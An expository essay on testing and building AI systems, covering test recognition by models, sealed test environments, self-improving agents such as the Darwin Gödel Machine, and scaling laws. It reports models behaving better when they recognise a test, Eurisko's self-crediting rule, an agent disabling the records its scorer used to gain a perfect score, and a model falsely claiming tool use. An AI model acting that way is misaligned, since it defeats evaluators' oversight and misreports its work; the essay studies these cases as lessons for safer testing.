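Littlewood and Strigini stress that test cases have to be statistically representative of real use. A program's reliability depends on both the program and the setting in which it runs, and at the time nobody knew how to convert a reliability figure for one setting into a figure for another. With ordinary software, the difficulty is predicting what users will do. A capable machine adds another difficulty, because it may be able to tell a test from real use.

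People often adapt to the rules they face. *Complex Systems for AI Safety*, part of Dan Hendrycks's textbook on AI safety, gives the example of a tax on bachelors in Argentina around 1900. Men who could prove that a woman had turned them down did not have to pay, so some bachelors paid women to claim they had refused a proposal. The authorities could then no longer use failed proposals to identify the men who wanted to marry.

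Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues (2026) report in *EvalDetectBench* that today's leading language models can often tell when they are being evaluated. Their tool measures how reliably a model recognises tests and how easily models recognise a particular test. It draws on records of real use and of the evaluations that AI companies report for new models. The records of real use are needed because a model that called every conversation a test would identify every test, even if it could not tell tests from real use.

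Recognition matters only if the model then behaves differently, but when it does, the effect on the statistics can be drastic. If a machine recognises a share *r* of the trials and is on its best behaviour in those, only the remaining trials are informative about real use, and the limit on the failure rate becomes

$$p \approx \frac{3}{(1-r)\,n}.$$

If the machine recognises 90 per cent of 3 million clean trials as tests, the upper limit on the failure rate rises from one in a million to one in 100,000. If it recognises 99.9 per cent, the limit is one in a thousand, the same as for 3,000 trials it could not recognise. Even this assumes that the unrecognised trials are typical of real use. It is therefore worth measuring how recognisable a test is, and replacing an easily recognised test may do more good than running it a thousand times more often.

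Test recognition can also confuse a comparison between two models. If the newer model breaks the rules less often in a test but recognises the test more often, the improvement could come from better motives, better recognition, or both. Comparing only the runs in which a model did not mention a test would help somewhat, though a model can suspect a test without writing that down.

Small changes in a task can also change what a system does. A robot that refuses to give a parcel to a stranger may hand it over when the stranger asks in different words. If the robot has a 98 per cent chance of getting each of ten close variants of a task right, and the results are independent, it has only about an 82 per cent chance of getting all ten right. Testers who want to know how far they can rely on the robot should therefore count a task as passed only if it gets every variant right.

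### Tests that reach the outside world

Loosemore wanted his machines to deal with a real environment, but the more a test resembles the real world, the more harm a machine may be able to do. Suppose testers tell the delivery robot's software that it is driving through a simulated town, but its commands mistakenly go to a real robot. It may then take risks with real pedestrians that it would otherwise take only with simulated ones.

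The usual worry is that a machine will behave well only in tests, which makes it dangerous when it correctly recognises real life. A machine that behaves less carefully in tests is also dangerous, because it may mistake real life for a test. Researchers would like a machine that behaves the same way in both, and they can test for this by varying how real a scenario seems while keeping the task the same.

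Wilson's preferred methods could help prevent mistakes about whether an experiment is sealed off. "No message from the test machine can reach an outside network" is an exact statement about a fairly simple system, much like the properties that engineers proved of seL4. A formal check could cover the containment even if nobody can yet prove anything useful about the AI being tested. It would have to cover the actual set-up, because a proof about the intended one would not apply if somebody had connected the wrong cable.

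A machine with no route to the outside world encounters only what its testers put in, and they will leave out whatever they did not think of. This isolation makes Loosemore's simple virtual worlds safe, but it also makes them a weak test of how a mind would cope with surprises.

### From small systems to larger ones

Researchers who fear a large machine can start with small ones and work up. *Complex Systems for AI Safety* warns that a large system may be unsafe even if smaller ones were safe, because new properties can appear abruptly as a system grows. It still recommends this approach because enlarging a safe system step by step is more likely to produce a safe large one than building a large, complex system from scratch. Goertzel and Yudkowsky could both have accepted these claims, but Yudkowsky would add that the step-by-step approach could still be unlikely to succeed.

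In other kinds of engineering, designers can get some of the assurance they need by testing under exaggerated conditions. A bridge that holds twice its permitted load will almost certainly hold the permitted load. Littlewood and Strigini point out that this usually doesn't work for software, because software fails on particular and often obscure combinations of events. There is rarely a single kind of stress that a tester can increase. Nobody knows, for example, what doubling the load would mean in a test of a robot's honesty.

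They also give a formula for estimating the chance of another success after a run of successes. If a method has worked *n* times out of *n*, and nothing else is known about it, the chance that it will work the next time is (n + 1)/(n + 2). After nine safe enlargements of a machine, the chance that the tenth will also be safe is 10/11, or about 91 per cent. The formula treats all the steps as alike, so this estimate is optimistic if new abilities appear at the tenth. A 9 per cent risk may be acceptable when the worst outcome is a lost parcel, but it is far too high if the tenth machine could do irreversible damage. Smaller steps help only if researchers have other reasons to think less can go wrong in each.

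Working upwards also requires somebody to stop when a test goes badly. Tests are much better at giving a reason to stop than at showing that a machine is safe, because a few clear failures are enough to hold back a release, but some risk remains even after millions of passes.

After a failure, developers will want to repair the machine and try again. Littlewood and Strigini warn that a repair can introduce a new fault, with no limit to how much worse it could be than the old one. In one command and control system they examined, repairs also improved reliability more and more slowly. Between the 40th and 130th failures, total testing time grew almost twelvefold, while the average time to the next failure grew less than fourfold.

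Repairing a learning machine may involve further training, which can change behaviour unrelated to the fault. Tests passed before the repair then count for less, because the repaired machine is somewhat different. If the developers used the failed tests to guide the repair, passing those tests afterwards is also weak evidence, and the developers need new tests that the machine has not met in any form.

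## Complete systems that were built and tested

Nobody had built a complete AGI by 2005, as Wilson pointed out to Loosemore. But researchers had been building more limited complete systems for decades, often because they, like Loosemore, thought that separate parts reveal little about a mind.

### Early calls for whole systems

The cognitive scientist Allen Newell made an early case for testing complete systems in his 1973 essay *You Can't Play 20 Questions with Nature and Win*. Psychologists were then testing one either-or question after another, such as whether people search their memory item by item or all at once. Newell doubted that the answers would add up to a theory of the mind. He suggested building complete models of how people do a task, studying everything involved in one complex task such as chess, or writing a single program that performs many tasks. He later helped develop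 Soar, one of the programs Porter cited against Loosemore.

In 1991 Brooks argued that researchers should build complete robots at every stage, however simple, and run them in the real world. His robots had layers of control. The lowest layer kept a robot from hitting things, the next made it wander, and a third sent it towards distant places. Engineers made each layer work in a real building before they added another.

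One of these robots, Herbert, roamed the offices at MIT and collected drink cans. Its parts hardly communicated with one another. The arm began to search for a can when the wheels stopped turning, and the hand closed when something came between its fingers. If a person put a can in the hand, Herbert grasped it and took it home, although nobody had written a rule for this case. Brooks reported that, unexpectedly, explicit models of the world only hindered such simple robots. But his engineers had designed the layers by hand, so Herbert tested a complete system that formed no concepts of its own.

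David Kirsh, another cognitive scientist, replied the same year in *Today the Earwig, Tomorrow Man?* He accepted that a creature can do much without concepts when its surroundings supply the cue for each action. But he thought people need concepts to plan for things they can't see and to consider what others believe. A delivery robot can dodge pedestrians by reacting to them, but it has to plan ahead if the ferry it needs will stop running before the robot gets there. The later theorem by Richens and colleagues fits his distinction, since it requires a world model only of agents that can achieve goals over many steps.

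### A version of AIXI that runs

AIXI was a formula that no computer could evaluate until Veness, Ng and colleagues (2009), in *A Monte-Carlo AIXI Approximation*, turned it into a program for an ordinary workstation. Hutter was one of the authors. They had to replace both of the formula's main parts and add a third:

- **Learning.** The program considers only models that predict the next bit of experience from a limited number of recent bits. Each model is a tree of questions about those bits, with a probability at the end of every branch. Smaller trees get more weight, as shorter programs do in AIXI.
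- **Planning.** AIXI averages over every possible future. For each decision, the program samples between 250 and 25,000 imagined futures, depending on the game, and spends more of them on the actions that look promising.
- **Exploration.** AIXI explores whenever the information is worth the cost, but the program looked only 2 to 12 steps ahead and would have missed most of the benefit. The designers therefore made it act at random some of the time, and less often as it gained experience.

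The learning method uses context tree weighting to calculate the exact Bayesian average over all trees up to a chosen depth, which is the maximum number of bits they look back. There are 458,330 such trees at a depth of five, but the computation grows only in proportion to the depth. The designers chose the depth, the planning distance and the rate of random exploration for each game.

The program played eight small games without being given the rules, and it received its observations and rewards only as bits. For comparison, a simpler planner played the same games, evaluating each possible next action by simulating random moves after it. The scores are average rewards per step over 5,000 steps, with random exploration switched off.

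| Game | Steps of experience | Score | Score with the simpler planner |
|---|---|---|---|
| Corridor maze | 5,000 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| Cheese maze | 2,500 | 1.28 | 1.25 |
| Tiger | 25,000 | 1.12 | 1.11 |
| Extended Tiger | 50,000 | 3.97 | −0.97 |
| 4 × 4 grid | 25,000 | 0.24 | 0.24 |
| Noughts and crosses | 500,000 | 0.60 | 0.59 |
| Biased rock-paper-scissors | 10,000 | 0.25 | 0.20 |
| Kuhn poker | 5,000,000 | 0.06 | 0.06 |

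Veness and colleagues describe all eight results as optimal or nearly so. One can check this for Tiger, where one of two doors hides a tiger and the other hides gold. Opening the right door gives a reward of 10, and opening the wrong one gives −100. Listening gives −1 and reports the tiger's position correctly 85 per cent of the time. After one listen, opening the better door is worth 0.85 × 10 − 0.15 × 100 = −6.5 on average. If two listens agree, the chance of being right rises to 97 per cent and opening is worth about 6.7. The best policy is to listen until one position is two reports ahead, then open the better door, which gives an average reward of about 1.08 per step. The program's average of 1.12 matches this, allowing for chance.

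In Extended Tiger, the player also has to stand up before opening a door, and listening works only while sitting. The simpler planner simulated standing up and then acting at random, which often led to the tiger. It scored close to −1 per step, which is what a player gets by only listening. The full program could plan the whole sequence.

The largest test was a version of the arcade game Pacman with about 10^60 possible states. The program could see only the walls around its current square and some hints about nearby food and ghosts. It learned to avoid walls, find food and run from ghosts, but not to chase the ghosts after eating a power pill, when they are harmless. It also behaved erratically in long, empty corridors. Its short memory may be part of the reason. The program used at most the last 96 bits, and each step of the game took up 26, so it remembered fewer than four steps.

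Loosemore had predicted that a Bayesian machine would gradually stop working, but the Pacman program kept improving with more experience and planning. But it didn't have to learn what a ghost was, because the designers gave it a bit that meant "ghost visible in this direction". Veness and colleagues thought it unrealistic to expect their program to cope with real images or sound. Loosemore expected the trouble to come from the machinery for learning concepts, which the experiments left out.

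The program also needed a discouraging amount of experience. It took five million steps to play Kuhn poker well, and that game uses a deck of only three cards. *A Direct Approximation of AIXI Using Logical State Abstractions* (2022) addresses part of this problem by making it easier for people to supply background knowledge as logical statements. That may help the program, but it makes the test less like the one Loosemore wanted.

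More recent work has been largely theoretical. *Universal AI maximizes Variational Empowerment* (2025) analyses Self-AIXI, an agent that learns to predict its own actions and so can improve its estimates without exhaustively searching possible futures. In 2026, Genewein and colleagues still called algorithms of this family impractical, noting that brute-force versions would need very rapidly growing computing power for even a steady rise in intelligence.

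### Eurisko

Lenat's self-modifying program Eurisko, from around 1980, belonged to the opposite tradition. It used some of its rules of thumb to invent and improve other rules. Wilson saw it as an example of how builders usually fall back on trial and error when a system disappoints them.

Eurisko's best-known result came from a war game in which players design a fleet of spaceships within a budget. The program ran simulated battles overnight, and Lenat sorted through its output in the morning. In 1981 its fleet of many slow, heavily armed ships won the American national tournament. The organisers changed the rules for 1982, and a new Eurisko design won again. Lenat gave himself about 60 per cent of the credit for the first win and the program 40, so this was a test of the program and Lenat working together.

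Eurisko also surprised Lenat by producing a rule that gained a high rating without earning it. The program rated its rules by how much they contributed to valuable discoveries, and this rule found discoveries that the program already valued and added itself to the list of their discoverers. Lenat had to prevent the program from changing part of its code.

In 1984 Lenat and John Seely Brown tried to explain why Eurisko and an earlier program, AM, had worked. AM had rediscovered many ideas in elementary mathematics by making small changes to short programs written in Lisp. They concluded that Lisp was so close to mathematics that a small change to a program often produced another meaningful idea. A small change to a rule of thumb usually produced nonsense, so Lenat had to invent a language for Eurisko in which such changes were more often useful.

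Lenat's experience bears on Loosemore's concept-builder story. A search can succeed when some nearby designs are improvements, and his experience suggests that whether they are depends partly on the notation used for the designs. But somebody had to find a good notation first. Lenat then spent decades on Cyc, a project to enter common-sense knowledge by hand, because he had come to think that a machine needs to know a great deal before it can learn much by itself.

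### Thórisson's argument and AERA

Kristinn Thórisson, an AI researcher at Reykjavik University, reached a conclusion close to Loosemore's after a decade of building large systems by hand. *From Constructionist to Constructivist A.I.* (Thórisson, 2009) describes hand-built AI as an approach in which people write the modules and decide how to connect them. He thought this could produce useful machines but never a general intelligence, because abilities such as attention and learning have to operate throughout the system.

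He offered two of his own projects as evidence. One helped Honda's ASIMO robot play board games with children by combining vision, speech and gesture. The other was an artificial radio host that learned, while talking to people, to avoid interruptions and awkward pauses. Both worked, but the builders had fixed what each module could receive and send, so the systems could not reorganise themselves as they learned, and removing any one module broke the whole system.

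Thórisson's largest system had more than 80 modules. Eighty modules form 3,160 pairs that might affect each other, and 160 modules would form 12,720. He found that loosely connected modules often interacted in rare and complicated ways that the developers struggled to understand. His team's methods for building large systems were better than the standard ones, but the improvement was only proportional to the effort.

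Thórisson proposed that developers write very small, simple components and let the system assemble and rewrite them itself. An early system of this kind, Loki, took part in live theatre performances in Paris in 2005. He said Loki proved that the idea could run on existing hardware, but that much work remained on how to build, debug and analyse such systems.

The argument rests on experience with two systems, which can't establish that every hand-designed architecture will fail. Thórisson partly acknowledged this. He was right that human designers would not specify the internal organisation of the most general later systems, but that organisation came from training large networks, which was not the method he proposed.

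Thórisson, Eric Nivel and others then built AERA, a system that starts with a small "seed" of code and goals and writes its own models of cause and effect. It keeps or drops each model according to how well the model predicts. In their main demonstration, AERA watched two people hold mock television interviews about recycling. By the builders' account, it could take over either role after about 20 hours. It asked or answered questions in grammatical sentences, pointed at objects and took turns at the right moments, although nobody had programmed the grammar or the rules of conversation.

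AERA comes closer to Loosemore's standard than the Pacman program does, because it learned on its own how words, gestures and goals fit together. But the test covered only one kind of conversation about a small set of objects. A stronger test would have also given AERA a different task with the same seed, and compared it with a hand-built interviewer.

### Novamente, OpenCog and Hyperon

Goertzel agreed with Loosemore that a mind with limited computing power is bound to be complex, but he thought careful designers could steer the complexity. His system Novamente combined logical inference, evolutionary learning and other methods. In *A System-Theoretic Analysis of Focused Cognition*, Goertzel (2006) argued that these methods would work together only if designers tuned each one to the rest, so choosing a plausible method for every component would not be enough.

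He predicted that two features of a mind, a sense of self and a moving focus of attention, would emerge if people finished the system and educated it in a shared environment. His explanation was a repeating cycle. The system combines ideas into new ones, looks for simple explanations of the results, then combines those. With F for combining, B for explaining, S for the system's ideas and I for new input, each round is

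$$S(t+1)=B\big(F(S(t)+I(t))\big).$$

Most ideas change or disappear as the cycle repeats, but some patterns keep re-forming. Goertzel suggested that the self is one of these patterns. In the delivery robot, the idea "the thing that gets wet when I enter the river" might keep re-forming because it helps explain many other experiences.

Goertzel wrote that this had not yet appeared in experiments. The formula also specifies very little, since F and B stand for whatever methods the designers choose. To test the prediction, somebody would have to say beforehand what measurement would count as evidence of a self.

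Goertzel released much of the design as the open-source project OpenCog in 2008. Related software controlled virtual dogs that learned tricks from people by imitation and reward. He and his colleagues later started over with OpenCog Hyperon, built around a programming language, MeTTa, in which programs can inspect and rewrite themselves. An early version came out in 2024. The project has produced tools and demonstrations of individual methods, but as of late 2026 there appears to be no published test in which a complete Hyperon system grew up in an environment and developed a self as Goertzel predicted. Because his prediction was about a finished system, two decades of work have produced little evidence for or against it.

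### Two procedures for self-improvement

Two designs with similar names allow the most direct comparison between proof and trial. Schmidhuber (2003), in *Gödel Machines*, described a machine that changes its own code only after proving that the change is useful:

1. The designers write axioms that describe the hardware, the starting program, the rewards, the cost of computing and whatever they know about the environment.
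2. The machine starts work with an ordinary problem-solving program. Alongside it runs a second program that searches for proofs.
3. The search program generates possible rewrites of the machine's code and tries to prove one statement about each, that making this change now has a higher expected utility than leaving the code as it is.
4. When it finds such a proof, the machine makes the change. The new code may replace anything, including the search program.

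In the third step, the machine compares making a change now with leaving its code alone and continuing to search, so it can reject a useful change if waiting would lead to a better one. Suppose a robot with 100 days left finds a change that would save it one minute a day, or 100 minutes in total. If making that change would stop it from finding another tomorrow that would save three minutes a day for 99 days, or 297 minutes, it should wait. Schmidhuber proved that any change the machine makes is the best available in this sense, given its axioms, its utility function and its resources.

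The machine has to ignore any change it can't prove is an improvement, even if the change is a good one. If a rewrite replaces the search program, Löb's theorem also makes it hard to prove that the successor can be trusted. According to *Hyper Algorithm Design Agent* (2026), nobody could build a workable version until capable language-model agents arrived, and the systems that followed dropped the requirement for proof.

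The best known of these is the Darwin Gödel Machine. Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Darwin Gödel Machine*, argue that nobody can prove in practice whether most changes to an AI system will help. A tool for running tests sounds useful to a programming agent, for example, but a tool designed for one set-up may confuse the agent when it works with others. Their procedure relies on trials:

1. Start an archive with one coding agent. It consists of a language model, which never changes, and a small program that lets the model run commands and edit files.
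2. Choose a parent from the archive. Agents with high scores and few working offspring have the best chance, but every agent that falls short of a perfect score has some chance.
3. Give the record of a task that the parent failed to a separate language model, which proposes one general improvement.
4. Have the parent make that improvement to a copy of its own code.
5. Test the new agent on ten programming tasks, and on more if it does well.
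6. Add it to the archive if it can still edit code, even if it scored worse than its parent. Then return to step 2.

The rule for choosing parents gives weak agents a chance of being chosen. An agent that solves 50 per cent of tasks and has four working offspring gets a weight of 0.5/5 = 0.10. One that solves 20 per cent and has no offspring gets about 0.047, so the search picks it about half as often. Once the stronger agent has ten working offspring, the weaker one is more likely to be chosen.

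### What the Darwin Gödel Machine achieved

After 80 rounds, the best agent solved 50 per cent of the tasks in a sample from SWE-bench, a collection of real bugs in Python software, up from 20 per cent for the first agent. On the full Polyglot benchmark, a set of exercises in several programming languages, the score rose from 14.2 to 30.7 per cent. The best agents had better tools for editing files, and they made several attempts at a task before choosing which attempt to use.

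Zhang and colleagues also removed parts of the method to see what each contributed. These scores come from samples of tasks:

| Version | SWE-bench | Polyglot |
|---|---|---|
| Full method | 50.0% | 38.0% |
| Always choose the best agent as parent | 39.7% | 30.0% |
| First agent makes every change | 39.0% | 28.0% |
| Keep only the latest working agent | 23.0% | 14.0% |

The archive made the largest difference. On SWE-bench, two ancestors of the winning agent had scored below their parents, and a search that kept only improvements would have discarded them. Self-improvement in the strict sense, where better agents make better changes, accounted for 11 of the 30 points gained on SWE-bench. That comparison somewhat favours the full method, because a run of it cost about $22,000, while a run of either of the last two versions in the table cost $10,000.

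The lesson about parents may not apply to every system. SICA, the Self-Improving Coding Agent, uses the simpler rule of always letting its best agent make the next change. *Recursive Self-Improvement on a Budget* (2026) reports that SICA's score rose from 17 to 53 per cent, on a different sample of SWE-bench tasks.

Only about half of the agents that the Darwin Gödel Machine produced could still edit code. This failure rate is acceptable in a sealed test environment, where the archive can supply another parent. The same method would be a poor way to improve the only copy of a machine already in use.

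Some of the improvements also depended on the language model. When Zhang and colleagues put Claude 3.7 Sonnet into the best SWE-bench agent, it solved 59.5 per cent of tasks, compared with 19.0 per cent in the original agent. But when they put the same model into the best Polyglot agent, the score rose only from 35.6 to 36.8 per cent. They took this as further evidence that the improvements carry over, but the Polyglot gain is only about three more solutions on 225 exercises, which could easily be luck.

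The language model sometimes claimed to have used a tool when it hadn't, and in a separate experiment the researchers ran the procedure to reduce these false claims. One agent received a perfect score after only two changes by disabling the records that the scoring method relied on, contrary to its instructions. The false claims continued. The researchers discovered the tampering by reading the code. Another agent made real progress but received a lower score.

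Requiring a proof would not have prevented this. If the designers of a Gödel machine had written the same scoring method into its utility function, the machine could have proved that disabling the records would raise its expected utility, and the change would have been correct by that measure. Eurisko's self-promoting rule exploited the same kind of gap between a measure and what people wanted from it. Proofs and trials both evaluate a change by a measure that people chose, so somebody still has to check that the measure matches what they wanted.

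### Follow-ups in 2026

The original Darwin Gödel Machine could not change the step that proposes improvements. It could still get better at improving itself because its test tasks and its changes to itself both involved programming. An agent that learned to write better poems would not get better at editing its own code. *Hyperagents* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) therefore combines the agent that does the task and the agent that proposes changes into one program that can rewrite both agents.

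They tried this on two tasks outside programming. One was to predict whether conferences had accepted research papers. The other was to write reward functions for training a simulated four-legged robot. The scores are medians of five runs on new test tasks, on a scale where higher is better:

| Method | Paper decisions | Robot rewards |
|---|---|---|
| First agent | 0.00 | 0.060 |
| Original Darwin Gödel Machine | 0.00 | 0.000 |
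| Same, adapted by hand to each task | 0.590 | 0.348 |
| Hyperagents | 0.710 | 0.372 |

The gain on paper decisions is smaller than it looks, since the first agent scored zero only for giving its answers in the wrong format. The difference between hyperagents and the hand-adapted version could also be due to chance. But the system reached those scores without a person rewriting the improvement step for each task. It added a lasting memory and a way to track its own performance, and these helped when the researchers moved it to a third task, grading answers to olympiad mathematics problems.

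In the robot task, the agents had written rewards only for walking forwards during development. In the final test they had to make the robot raise its body as high as possible, and nearly all the best hyperagents found rewards that made it jump. The hand-adapted version often got stuck on rewards that made it stand tall.

Other researchers changed how the search chooses parents. The Huxley-Gödel Machine scores an agent on its own results combined with those of all its descendants. Suppose agent A solved 10 of 20 tasks and its descendants solved 12 of 60, while agent B solved 8 of 20 and its descendants solved 33 of 60. A did better on its own, but B is the more promising parent because B and its descendants solved 41 of 80 tasks, compared with 22 of 80 for A and its descendants. *Hierarchical Self-Improvement* (2026) describes a theorem linking this measure to Schmidhuber's Gödel machine.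 Under certain assumptions, a machine that knew the measure's true value could do whatever a Gödel machine does, but a real search can only estimate that value from limited trials.

The highest scores came from giving agents better evidence about their mistakes. In *Mendel Gödel Machine*, Liu, Liu and colleagues (2026) let an agent compare its failures on several tasks, or compare its attempt at a task with that of an agent from another family. The score on Polyglot rose from 50.8 to 93.3 per cent while the open-weight model stayed the same. The finished program reached 96.9 per cent with a different model, so the improvements were not specific to the first model.

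Liu and colleagues also proved that such comparisons help in a simplified model of the search. In the model, an agent consists of many choices, each right or wrong, and it solves a task if all the choices that matter for the task are right. If 80 of 100 choices are right and a task depends on five of them, the chance of success is about 0.8^5, or 33 per cent. Correcting one more choice raises it to about 35 per cent, so most corrections bring a small improvement. The proof doesn't cover a case like Loosemore's concept-builders, where no single correction brings any improvement. The results on real tasks suggest that programming agents are more like the model than like Loosemore's case. They are weaker evidence about minds in general, because the search started with a language model that could already program.

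None of these systems has shown that self-improvement speeds up without limit. Zhang and colleagues say this explicitly about hyperagents, which worked on fixed sets of tasks with language models that did not change. In their main experiments, people had also fixed how the system chose parents and scored results.

*Statistical Gödel Machines* (Wu, Yin and colleagues, 2025) proposes a procedure that lies between these two. Instead of a proof, it requires statistical evidence that a change improves a chosen score, and it limits the risk of error over the whole series of changes. For example, if the designers accept a 5 per cent risk of ever adopting a harmful change and expect to test 100 changes, they could allow each a risk of 0.05 per cent. A stricter limit lets fewer bad changes through, but also rejects more good ones and requires more trials. Wu and colleagues have shown that a program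 can follow this procedure over a short run, but they have not yet shown that the error rate stays within the limit over a long one.

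## How well the behaviour of large trained networks can be predicted

Large language models make it possible to test Loosemore's first premise on a scale that was impossible in 2005. A language model is a network of simple units, each of which multiplies its inputs by adjustable weights, adds up the results and passes on a number. In pretraining, the first and usually longest stage of training, the network processes a huge collection of text, assigning a probability to every possible next token, which is a word or part of a word. Its loss is the negative logarithm of the probability it gave to the token that came next. If the next token is "ford" and the network gave it a probability of 0.2, the loss is −ln 0.2, or about 1.6. With a probability of 0.5, the loss would be about 0.7.

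Gradient descent then changes every weight *w* slightly, in the direction that lowers the loss *L*:

$$w \leftarrow w - \eta\,\frac{\partial L}{\partial w}$$

The learning rate η sets the step size. The developers know this rule completely, and it contains nothing about grammar, arithmetic or honesty.

These models meet some of Loosemore's conditions for a complete system. They have billions of interacting parts that adapt during training, and they form their own concepts, which is why Yudkowsky and Soares describe them as grown. But the text they learn from does not react to them, and it describes a world that people have already sorted into words. Later, during reinforcement learning, a model acts and receives results and rewards. That is closer to what Loosemore wanted, although developers build most of the environments and the scoring, and usually freeze the weights before release. The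 models are therefore a good test of whether global behaviour can be derived from local rules, though an imperfect one of his claims about a mind that manages on its own for a lifetime.

### Scaling laws

Researchers can predict the loss itself quite well. Lourie, Cho and colleagues (2026), in *Small-Scale Experiments*, give the most widely used formula, which relates the loss to the number of weights *p* and the number of training tokens *d*. With the letters changed, it is

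$$L(p,d)=E+\frac{A}{p^{\alpha}}+\frac{B}{d^{\beta}} .$$

E is the loss that would remain with unlimited weights and data, because text is never fully predictable. The other two terms shrink as the model and its training data grow. Researchers find the five constants by training many small models and fitting the formula to their losses.

Jordan Hoffmann and colleagues at DeepMind made the best-known extrapolation of this kind in 2022. They trained over 400 models, most of them with fewer than 10 billion weights, and obtained E = 1.69, A = 406.4, α = 0.34, B = 410.7 and β = 0.28. DeepMind's largest language model at the time, Gopher, had 280 billion weights and was trained on 300 billion tokens. The formula predicts a loss of 1.69 + 0.05 + 0.25 = 1.99 for Gopher. Most of the avoidable loss comes from the last term, so Gopher had too little data for its size. A model with 70 billion weights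 and 1.4 trillion tokens would need roughly the same computing power, and its predicted loss is 1.69 + 0.08 + 0.16 = 1.93. DeepMind built that model, Chinchilla, and it beat Gopher on most of the tasks DeepMind tested.

The formula's constants are less certain than its forecast. In 2024 Tamay Besiroglu and colleagues refitted the formula to data recovered from the paper and got a floor of 1.82 instead of 1.69. Their version gives losses of 2.00 for Gopher and 1.97 for Chinchilla. The two fits differ by 0.13 on the floor but by only 0.04 on Chinchilla's loss, and both correctly give Chinchilla the lower loss.

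Lourie and colleagues found the same pattern when they fitted the law repeatedly to separate samples of 128 runs at each of four small sizes. The fits agreed near the data but diverged further out, where the forecast depends increasingly on the floor. Small experiments therefore predict a model ten times larger much better than one ten thousand times larger. Long extrapolations can still succeed, as when OpenAI accurately forecast GPT-4's final loss from models trained with at most a ten-thousandth of its computing power.

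These laws also depend on how carefully researchers train the small models. In 2020 Jared Kaplan and colleagues concluded that the number of weights should grow much faster than the amount of data, so several laboratories built models that were too large for their data. Later work traced much of the disagreement between Kaplan's and Hoffmann's results to details such as how long each group took to raise the learning rate at the start of training.

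Scaling laws weaken one of Loosemore's conclusions without refuting his premise. Researchers used a series of small models to forecast the loss of a large model of the same kind before building it, whereas Loosemore thought they would need a complete version. But nobody derived the constants in these laws from gradient descent, so there is still no known way to derive the global behaviour from the local rules.

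### Carrying settings from small models to large ones

Developers also have to choose a learning rate and other settings for each model, and trying hundreds of options on the largest models would take too much computing. Mathematics can partly predict how these settings should change with a model's size. Suppose a unit adds up *n* inputs, each about 1 in size. Common training methods change every weight by about the learning rate, η, at each step. These changes tend to push the unit's output in the same direction, so the output changes by about *n*η. With 256 inputs and η = 0.001, that is about 0.26. With 4,096 inputs it is about 4.1, which is enough to wreck what the network has learned. Dividing the learning rate by 16 brings the change back to 0.26.

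Greg Yang, Edward Hu and colleagues worked out rules of this sort for every part of a network, so that the best settings for a small model are close to the best for a large one. They tuned a model with 40 million weights and used its settings to train one with 6.7 billion. The larger model did better than the published results for a GPT-3 model of that size, and the tuning took 7 per cent as much computation as the training.

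This is a derivation of large-scale behaviour from local rules, and it saves a great deal of money. But it only keeps training stable as the network grows, and gives no information about what the network will learn.

Lourie and colleagues found another reason why settings carry over. Among models with 4 million weights, 7.9 per cent of randomly chosen settings came within a small fixed distance of the best loss, compared with 28.1 per cent among models with 134 million. A researcher who tries four random settings therefore has a 72 per cent chance of missing that range at the smaller size and a 27 per cent chance at the larger. The team could not see the scaling law when they tried 4 settings at each size, but it was rough with 64 and accurate with 256. Earlier researchers had often not tuned their small models enough, and wrongly concluded that such models were too erratic to be useful.

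Their method resembles the experiments Loosemore proposed in 2005. To compare two positions for a standard component of the network, they trained over a thousand small models with one arrangement and nearly four hundred with the other. The comparison favoured the arrangement that most developers now use, which the field had taken almost three years to settle on. Contrary to what Loosemore would have expected, the number of settings that effectively matter fell towards one as the models grew, so at least this kind of interaction became simpler with size. They caution that this result might change under other definitions of the settings, such as Yang's.

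### The break in the trend

A scaling law predicts the loss of a given model, but not when somebody will build it or invent a better way to train it. *Perplexity and Intelligence*, published in November 2026 by OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, gives the losses of the company's models on a fixed sample of its own code that it had kept out of the training data. The loss was about 0.99 for GPT-3.5 and 0.91 for GPT-4, and recent models are below 0.8. In natural logarithms, the usual units, this means the typical probability given to the correct next token rose from about 37 per cent to over 45.

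*Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra and Denain 2026, with a colleague at the evaluation group METR) fits two straight lines to the figures. The loss fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by about 0.156 a year afterwards, seven times as fast. A fall from 0.90 to 0.76 would have taken more than six years at the old rate but takes less than eleven months at the new one.

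Almost nothing in the public record pointed to this change. Understanding AI's *It's the end of pretraining as we know it* described reports in late 2024 that OpenAI, Google and Anthropic were all disappointed with their latest large training runs. It also cited a dissenting analysis by SemiAnalysis, which said that Anthropic's unreleased model had improved about as much as expected and that the company was using it to train a smaller one. Anyone who extrapolated the 2022–2025 trend would have missed the change.

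OpenAI attributes the acceleration mostly to long-term research and investment in computing, and less to automation, though AI has already contributed to the design of its newest models. In *gw's Shortform* (2026), a LessWrong user similarly argues that OpenAI failed to scale up pretraining for two years and then applied the accumulated research and spare computing power all at once. That explanation fits the timing well, but outsiders cannot check it without knowing how much data and computing power went into each model.

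The philosopher Toby Ord worries that the shape of the curve is partly an artefact of measurement. In *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, thezvi doubts this but notes that OpenAI changed how it cuts text into tokens between GPT-4 and GPT-4o. If a passage has a total loss of 90, cutting it into 100 tokens gives an average of 0.9 and cutting it into 90 gives 1.0, even though the model predicts the passage equally well. An uncorrected change of this kind would hide some of the progress made before GPT-4o and make the later acceleration look steeper, but it would not explain a break in February 2026.

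### From loss to abilities

A model's loss is only a rough guide to what the model can do. Lourie, Hu and Cho (2025), in *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks*, re-examined 46 tasks from an earlier study and found that a simple curve linked loss to performance on 18 of them, or 39 per cent. On the other 28, performance improved abruptly, rose and fell, got worse as the loss fell, varied erratically, or showed no trend.

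Some of these trends also changed with the experimental set-up. On a conversational question-answering task, one collection of training text looked better than another when the researchers measured loss on web pages, but worse when they measured it on computer code. A test of common-sense reasoning gave a clean trend in one study and an irregular one in another that offered fewer answer choices. Lourie and colleagues suggest that better methods may remove some of these irregularities, so the figure of 39 per cent describes practice at the time and is not a permanent limit.

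More encouragingly, researchers had found by 2026 that models trained on the same text to the same loss tend to have the same abilities, even when they differ in size, architecture or settings. The loss therefore works as a coarse-grained description of a model that lets people ignore its billions of weights. Developers can use it to tell which of two designs is better, but they still need to test a model at a given loss to find out what it can do.

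The match also applies only to pretraining. Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, points out that loss does not reflect reinforcement learning. Kaplan, who led the 2020 work on scaling laws, is now Anthropic's chief science officer. IT之家's *Anthropic 回应 OpenAI“AI 限速”倡议*, a Chinese news report, gives his figures for four OpenAI models, with scores on an index that Anthropic uses to combine many tests:

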